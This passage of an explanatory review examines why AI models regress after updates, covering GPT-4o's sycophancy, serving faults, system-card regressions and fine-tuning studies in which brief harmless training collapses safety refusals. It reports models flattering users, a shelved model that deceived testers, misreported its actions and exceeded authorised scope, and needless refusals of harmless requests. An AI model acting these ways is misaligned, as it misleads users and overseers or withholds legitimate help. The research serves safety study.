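In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting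 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 70 per cent of the reward and user ratings the rest, the candid answer earns 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. If the primary signal's share drops to 60 per cent, the candid answer earns 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal still favours candour.

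This resembles over-optimisation more than forgetting, because the reward favoured the wrong answers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no training runs that isolate the cause. It also didn't say whether the update started from the previous version's weights. Its general description of post-training starts with a pretrained model, so the update may have had no earlier post-training to overwrite.

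Before release, OpenAI's offline tests raised no serious concern, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a trial comparing two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' doubts.

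OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests, and it had also used them to train the update. The A/B test was therefore likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 2 when it used reward models both to select training answers and to evaluate the results.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

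According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed both the prompt and the model within about two days, so a before-and-after comparison could not show how much each change contributed.

### Worse answers from unchanged weights

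A model can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced complaints about its Claude models in August and early September to faults in serving, the hardware and software that run a finished model:

- A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
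- A wrong setting occasionally made very unsuitable tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A compiler bug sometimes made the model miss the most probable next token. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it in August.

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

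The faults varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and the stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own. This gave outsiders one clue that training was not the cause, because a skill lost in training would be missing wherever the same weights ran.

In April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the reported problems to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. A bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic had also added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and tests without the line showed that it had lowered one evaluation score by 3 per cent. Anthropic introduced this line on the same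 day as Claude Opus 4.7, so users could easily have blamed the new model.

Stella Laurenzo had audited 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found, according to InfoQ (2026), that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms closely fit Anthropic's explanation, but a badly retrained model could also show them.

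### Successors that score lower

Developers publish better evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, because they can run the same tests on both versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) uses deliberately difficult conversations modelled on real use. The scores are the percentages of answers that did not break OpenAI's content rules:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
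|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 93.0 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| Self-harm | 87.4 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Graphic violence | 88.9 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 65.6 | 83.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 95.9 | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| Simple average of all eight categories | 90.9 | 91.6 | 90.5 |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant performs between its two predecessors on average, but a simple average of the category scores puts it slightly below both. OpenAI may have weighted the categories differently. It describes the lower scores for sexual content and self-harm as regressions, but says the larger drop for graphic violence has low statistical significance, perhaps because few conversations tested it.

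The card gives no training-related cause. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate why these results differed from the offline tests. For sexual content, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT has separate safeguards.

On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the model's overall score fell only from 55.4 to 54.1 per cent. Within that score, the model got 4.4 per cent better at asking for important missing information, but 10.1 per cent worse at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone to emergency care.

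Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.7 as better than Opus 4.6 at financial analysis and at using notes it had saved in files. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a reader's summary, also lists losses recorded in the card. The score on a test of finding particular passages in very long texts fell from 91.9 to 59.2 per cent at 256,000 tokens and from 78.3 to 32.2 at a million. The score on BrowseComp, a web research test, fell from 83.7 to 79.3.

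Anthropic explains the BrowseComp result by saying that Opus 4.6 benefits more from extra computation while answering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar reason for the drop on long texts (*Opus 4.7 Part 2*). As he understands it, Opus 4.6 achieved its score with a very large reasoning allowance that Opus 4.7 does not support. If so, at least part of the drop comes from losing that allowance rather than from training removing a skill.

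In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also did not meet the required standard for staying within what it was authorised to do.

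eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, did better on scope than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. The reports do not say whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on scope or only below the standard for release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, being less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and keeping within authorised limits. None of these reports gives scores or identifies a cause in training, so the case can't count as an example of forgetting.

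### Ruling out other causes

An outsider has to rule out at least four other explanations before attributing the loss of a skill to later post-training. Even then, the developer may have deliberately accepted the loss.

A deployed model's successor may have a new base model. If so, its post-training did not overwrite the old model's skills, because it started from different weights. Outsiders usually rely on the developer to tell them whether the base model changed. More recent knowledge suggests a new base model but does not prove it, since developers can also add recent data in post-training.

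When a model seems to lose a skill after an update, the system prompt or another product setting may have changed. An outsider can test for this by calling both versions through the API with the same prompt and reasoning effort. If the loss appears only in the app, the software around the model is more likely the cause.

Serving faults are harder to rule out because they can come and go, but repeating the test on different days and on several platforms helps. If a score drops by more than the usual variation between runs while the developer is still serving the same dated version, that suggests training is not the cause.

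A lower score may also reflect a change in the test. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after marking three more answers as incorrect, without changing the model. OpenAI warns in the web version of the GPT-5.3 Instant card that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures in earlier cards.

Published scores can change even on launch day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent, but OpenAI changed this to 2 per cent later that afternoon. It also changed the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Comparing Sol's first figure with Astra's second would have given a gap of 10.2 points, while the gap between the two later figures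 was 7.4.

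## Does later training weaken safety behaviour more than general skills?

Brief fine-tuning on harmless examples often weakens safety behaviour more than general skills. After training on only 100 such examples, some assistants gave harmful answers to most of a set of harmful requests that they had nearly always refused before, while losing much less of their general knowledge. But in longer training, one of the same models lost more knowledge than safety, and in several other studies safety held up better than the behaviour tested alongside it.

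### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing the two losses requires testing both safety behaviour and general skills before and after the same training run. A paper that reports only how often a model answers harmful requests can show that safety declined, but not that it declined more than general skills did.

Losses in safety and general skills also need comparable units. A model that starts at 70 per cent on a four-option exam can lose only 45 points before it is just guessing, whereas one that handles 95 per cent of harmful requests safely could in theory lose all 95. The correction for guessing described earlier converts an exam score into the share of questions the model could answer without guessing, and the percentage fall in that share is easier to compare with the percentage fall in safe answers. The comparison is still imperfect because a model with no safety training would also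 fail to give a harmful answer to some requests. A model that has lost three quarters of its safe answers may therefore have lost everything its safety training added.

A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe when tested only on harmful requests, so a safety test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). CapTrack's refusal measures provide a similar check for ordinary tasks.

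It also matters when the model learned each behaviour. Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, while they gain the knowledge tested in exams mostly in pretraining. If later training weakens refusals first, that may be because the model learned them recently, not because they concern safety. The fairest comparison is between refusals and another behaviour the model learned equally late.

### Harmful answers after harmless training

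*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* drew attention to the problem in 2023, reporting that training on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though harmful datasets had a larger effect. Anyone able to fine-tune a model can also deliberately remove most of its safeguards. Training on narrow tasks can weaken safety too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals in a small Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Mistral models gave more harmful answers after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

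Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and general skill in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4o mini then judged how many harmful requests received harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns convert the losses to the common scale described above.

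| Model, weights trained, examples | Harmful answers | MMLU | Safe answers lost | Knowledge lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, all, 100 | 6.2 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 55.0 | 74 | 31 |
| Llama, all, 5,000 | 6.2 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 28.0 | 69 | 93 |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 | 6.2 → 44.8 | 68.6 → 65.3 | 41 | 8 |
| Qwen, all, 100 | 7.3 → 63.6 | 74.3 → 69.7 | 61 | 9 |
| Qwen, all, 5,000 | 7.3 → 57.9 | 74.3 → 50.6 | 55 | 48 |
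| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 | 7.3 → 9.1 | 74.3 → 71.7 | 2 | 5 |

After training on 100 examples, which took only 25 steps, Llama and Qwen had both lost far more of their safe behaviour than of their knowledge. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen nearly to chance, and Qwen's losses of safe behaviour and knowledge were close. Safe behaviour declined sooner than knowledge, but not always by more. The rate of harmful answers was slightly lower after 5,000 examples than after 100, perhaps because a badly damaged model has trouble producing a usable answer to anything.

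LoRA protected both kinds of behaviour when training used 100 examples. With 5,000 examples, Llama's refusals still weakened under LoRA, while Qwen's hardly changed. These figures don't measure how much the models learned from Alpaca, so LoRA may have preserved more behaviour partly because the models learned less from the new data.

Extra safety training beforehand gave no reliable protection. Guo and colleagues trained some models on 256 or about 10,000 additional safety examples, after which the models gave no harmful answers to the test requests. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 85.7 per cent of the requests with the smaller safety set and 59.6 per cent with the larger one. For Qwen, the figures were 72.4 and 67.5 per cent.

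The researchers also tried to compare refusals with other recently trained skills. They trained the models on science questions or on facts from news articles, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Science scores fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent for Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen. Scores on the news facts fell from 46.2 to 39.8 per cent for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 per cent for Qwen.

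These losses are much smaller than the rise in harmful answers, but the models had learned little from the specialised training. Llama, for instance, had already scored 92.6 per cent in science before it. In three of the four cases, the Alpaca examples pushed the score below its level before the specialised training. Only Qwen clearly learned something, gaining 7.3 points on the news facts and keeping 5.8 of them after the Alpaca examples. This is the best sign here that new knowledge can outlast new safety training.

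### Where safety held up better

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models that other people had published, and compared each with the official assistant from the same family. The models have 1 to 2 billion weights. The table shows the average loss in points, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Behaviour | Eight Llama models | Four Qwen models |
|---|---:|---:|
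| Safe responses to harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

Models in both families lost more general skill than safety behaviour. The difference would probably be larger on the common scale, because guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions.

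The sample is small and mixed. It includes models whose makers removed refusals or trained on harmful data, and one of the eight Llama models is the pretrained model, which never had the assistant's post-training. Without that model, the Llama averages are 3.1 points for safety and 9.0 for general skill. The audit compares finished public models whose training data and settings all differ, so it cannot isolate a cause.

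One Qwen model trained to call software functions handled harmful requests safely 18.5 points more often than the original model, but did 29.7 points worse at answering harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would have missed these needless refusals and made the change look like an improvement.

Some kinds of training may not weaken safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested models after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with automatically checked answers, and found that their safety stayed the same or improved on five benchmarks. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on their own answers. However, the paper also cites work in which reinforcement learning weakened safeguards.

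### Harmlessness and helpfulness in sequence

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* comes closest to comparing equally recent behaviours. In this 2026 study, researchers used DPO with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one preference and then on another, in both orders. Two of the preferences were for harmless answers and helpful answers, each taught with up to 9,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices.

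The researchers measured each preference by its margin, β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] in the DPO loss given earlier, with β set to 0.3 and the original model as the reference. A margin of zero means training has not changed how strongly the model favours the preferred answer.

After harmlessness training, the average harmlessness margin was 0.925. Helpfulness training then lowered it by 23.6 per cent, to 0.707. In the reverse order, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8 per cent, from 0.731 to 0.228. The ratio of the harmless answer's probability to the rejected answer's was about 22 times its original value after the first stage and about 11 times after the second. The corresponding ratio for helpfulness fell from about 11 times its original value to about 2 times.

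A simpler measure shows a similar pattern. It is the share of pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer more than it originally had, and it would be about 50 per cent if training had no consistent effect. For harmlessness, the share was 67.0 per cent after the first stage and 61.4 per cent after the second, so the model lost about a third of its gain over 50 per cent. For helpfulness, the share fell from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent, a loss of about two thirds of the gain.

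The difference was larger still with another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Its harmlessness pairs gave a much stronger signal, and the average harmlessness margin was 14.07 after the first stage. Helpfulness training then raised it to 16.93. When helpfulness training came first, later harmlessness training reduced the share of pairs with a stronger preference for the helpful answer from 67.3 to 57.4 per cent, although the average helpfulness margin doubled. This can happen when a few pairs have very large gains while many others get worse.

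Safety was therefore the more durable preference in both datasets. But the researchers scored fixed pairs of answers instead of having the models write their own, and a model can prefer a refusal to one harmful answer yet still write a different harmful answer. The study also covers only one model, trained with LoRA, so it does not contradict the collapse in refusals that Guo and colleagues saw when they updated all the weights.

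Safety training can also do the reverse and make a model forget unsafe behaviour, which suggests a more general pattern. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first trained models on a mixture of ordinary tasks, safe examples, and biased, toxic or harmful examples. They then trained the models on safe examples only and checked how closely the models could still reproduce each part of the mixture.

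LLaMA-7B forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the ordinary tasks. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with about 330 million weights, forgot both at similar rates. The difference also disappeared when the safety training covered another kind of harm, for example when the unsafe examples were biased but the safety training dealt with toxicity.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that what larger models forget depends on its meaning, and that unsafe examples fade because they contradict the new data. If so, unsafe behaviour can be as fragile as safe behaviour when later training contradicts it. However, when the researchers alternated between unsafe and safe training, the models immediately recalled the unsafe examples they had seemed to forget.

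### Why refusals can go first

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model usually continues as it began, whether it opened with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" or started to comply. A small change in the odds of those opening words could therefore turn a refusal into a harmful answer, whereas mathematical skill depends on many steps throughout the answer.

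Guo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned Llama models had kept their earlier safety training by making them begin every answer with an apology, without changing their weights. Harmful answers fell from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the one trained on 10,000. Any fluent model might decline after being made to apologise, so part of the effect may be unrelated to earlier safety training. But the proportional drop was much larger in the second model, which suggests that it had kept some of what it learned from the additional examples.

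The researchers also copied internal states from a safe model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Copying states from earlier layers had a smaller effect, which suggests that much of the change happens late in the network. The 96.9 per cent figure is less informative, because a model calculates the scores for its next token directly from the last layer's state, and copying that state would restore almost any preference about the first word.

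Retraining results support the same account. After a model had been trained on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring its harmful answers back to zero, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. As with the forgotten facts in earlier experiments, such fast relearning suggests that the behaviour was hidden rather than erased. But a model that had learned to refuse everything would also give no harmful answers, and the general benchmarks in this experiment might not detect this.

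A second explanation is that the later data contain too few refusals. Alpaca gives a model nothing to refuse, so training on it does not reinforce refusals. However, 100 general instructions barely exercise exam knowledge either, so this does not explain why refusals are lost faster. The difference may be that every Alpaca example shows the model complying with a request, which trains it against refusing, while most exam subjects are simply not covered.

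The third explanation is a direct conflict between safety and helpfulness, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and for a new task point in opposing directions during fine-tuning. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found almost no opposition between the gradients for the new preference and the old one, which were nearly orthogonal in all eight training sequences, at angles of 88.4 to 90.4 degrees.

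The two papers studied different kinds of training, so both may be right. The second paper measured only the LoRA weights, at five to eight points per run. Orthogonal gradients don't rule out damage, as the earlier two-weight example showed. The preferences in HH-RLHF also interfered with each other. After harmlessness training alone, the preference for the helpful answer had strengthened in only 38.1 per cent of pairs, compared with a neutral 50 per cent.

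Guo and colleagues tested the role of conflict by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled the gradient from harmful training data. If conflict were the whole cause, these examples should have done little damage. They raised the ordinary Llama assistant's rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 52.7 per cent, about two thirds of the increase from a random 100, which raised it to 76.2 per cent. With a different way of ranking the examples, the low-conflict set led to more harmful answers than a random one for the Llama model with 10,000 additional safety examples (70.6 against 63.4 per cent). Conflict seems to make the loss worse, but the loss doesn't depend on picking examples that conflict strongly.

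Guo and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the curvature of the loss on refusals. In one part of the last layer, their measure of this curvature grew 11.2-fold after the 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions. However, they calculate it from the gradients on refusal examples, which tend to grow when a model stops refusing, so the increase may be as much a result of the lost refusals as a cause.

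The training settings probably matter too. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting of general skills at the same rate, until they chose gentler settings. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues that attributes much of the loss of safety to aggressive settings. It will be hard to tell how much of the fragility is specific to refusals and how much comes from the training settings until someone repeats the 100-example test with gentler settings and the same amount of learning.

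### Adding safety examples to later training

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the new data, as NVIDIA did with 4,000 examples for Nemotron-Cascade 2. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual objective as a weighted sum of the loss on refusals of harmful requests and the loss on answers to harmless ones. Putting more weight on refusals or adding more safety examples may make the model less useful.

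In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured how many safety examples it takes to preserve safety behaviour during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus up to 1,000 safety examples, and compared choosing the safety examples at random with a method they call behaviour-aware sampling.

For the second method, a classifier sorts the safety examples by whether the request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. The researchers keep only refusals of harmful requests and draw equally from each category of harm. The sorting is useful because safety datasets can contain examples that teach unhelpful behaviour. In this dataset, a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky received the reply that robbery is illegal, which the researchers classify as a needless refusal.

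Each cell gives a harm score from 0 to 4, followed by the percentage of harmful answers on SALAD-Bench, a test with requests designed to get around safeguards.

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Behaviour-aware sampling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.37 / about 58 | – |
| 50 | 2.16 / 50.7 | 2.07 / 46.9 |
| 150 | 1.48 / 27.4 | 1.19 / 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 / 14.4 | 0.80 / 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 / 8.7 | 0.61 / 7.8 |
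| 1,000 | 0.57 / 7.1 | 0.53 / 6.3 |

The number of examples matters more than how developers choose them. On both tests, 150 selected examples did about as well as an estimated 205 random ones, assuming performance changes linearly between 150 and 250 examples. With 500 examples, the two methods performed almost equally well. Careful selection is therefore most useful when good safety examples are scarce.

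The paper's abstract claims that 0.05 per cent additional data reduces harm by 41 per cent. The 41 per cent figure matches the result for a related selection method with 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000, not 0.05 per cent. Selecting 100 examples at random already reduced harm by 22 per cent.

More safety data also made the models refuse more harmless requests, whichever selection method was used. Increasing the safety examples from 500 to 1,000 reduced harmful answers only slightly further, so the extra caution did little to improve safety. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same, but they were measured on ordinary instructions, which are less likely to trigger a needless refusal than a question about killing a Python process.

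It is also unclear how much of this is retention. "LLaMA 2 7B" is usually the name of the pretrained model, not the chat version, and a pretrained model has little safety behaviour to lose. If the main experiment used the pretrained model, it measured how well the examples taught safety from scratch. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with assistants that had already gone through post-training. For Llama 3 Instruct, the harm score was 0.83 with 100 random examples and 0.70 with 100 selected ones.

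Developers can instead repair safety after the new training, which took Guo and colleagues only 10 to 50 examples, but the repair may undo some of the new learning. Zhao and colleagues found that safety training at the end made models forget ordinary tasks too, though more slowly than they forgot unsafe examples. In the repairs by Guo and colleagues, most general scores changed little, but one model lost 10.6 points on reading comprehension. Mixing safety examples into the new training from the start avoids a separate stage that could overwrite the new skill.

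### Penalties that respond to risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, protect safety with a KL penalty that changes during training. Their method, adaptive regularisation, estimates how risky each batch of examples is on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses that estimate s to set the weight of the penalty:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

total loss = (1 − β) · (ordinary training loss) + β · (KL divergence from the original model)

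If the penalty weight β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a harmless batch with a risk of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.14, so the model learns almost freely. A batch with a risk of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The risk estimate can come from a second language model that judges the answers, or from a small classifier that reads the first model's internal state before it answers. The classifier needs less compute, and across the models tested it separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

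Goel and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data raised the average rate of harmful answers across five models from 3.9 to 96.9 per cent. The rate was 8.8 per cent with a fixed KL constraint and 5.4 per cent with adaptive regularisation. Most of the protection therefore came from having a constraint, rather than from adapting it. Adapting it helped most in the two Qwen models and a Phi model, but made little difference in one Llama model and none in the other.

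Harmless training data are a harder case for this method. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, every training example was innocuous, so a good risk estimate would have stayed low and kept the penalty near its minimum while refusals disappeared. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety with harmless data. If so, the minimum penalty probably provides much of the protection, and a fixed penalty of that size might do nearly as well.

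A KL penalty should add few needless refusals, because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the training prompts. For the same reason, it can preserve needless refusals that the original model made, much as distillation brought back those of the safety teacher in Qiu's experiment. Goel and colleagues' harm scores would not detect these refusals, since refusing a harmless request never counts as harmful. Safety examples are easier to adjust than a KL penalty, because a developer can add borderline harmless requests with helpful answers to the same mix.

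Most methods that add a safety loss control its average, which can improve even when the model fails to refuse some harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead proposes limiting the rate of safety regressions, much as a developer might limit negative flips. It reports fewer regressions and better performance on the new task than with weighted averages.

Researchers disagree about whether every remedy must sacrifice some safety or capability. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how much capability a model can gain without losing safety. These limits depend partly on how much the safety data and the new data overlap. Goel and colleagues argue that the trade-off results from training objectives that do not adapt and is not fundamental.

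Both could be right about different requests. A model can learn to solve equations and still refuse to help with a poisoning, because the two requests have little in common. The trade-off is harder to avoid in fields like toxicology, where a student and a poisoner may ask almost the same question. Training the model to answer more of those questions will probably produce some harmful answers, while training it to refuse more will turn away some students.
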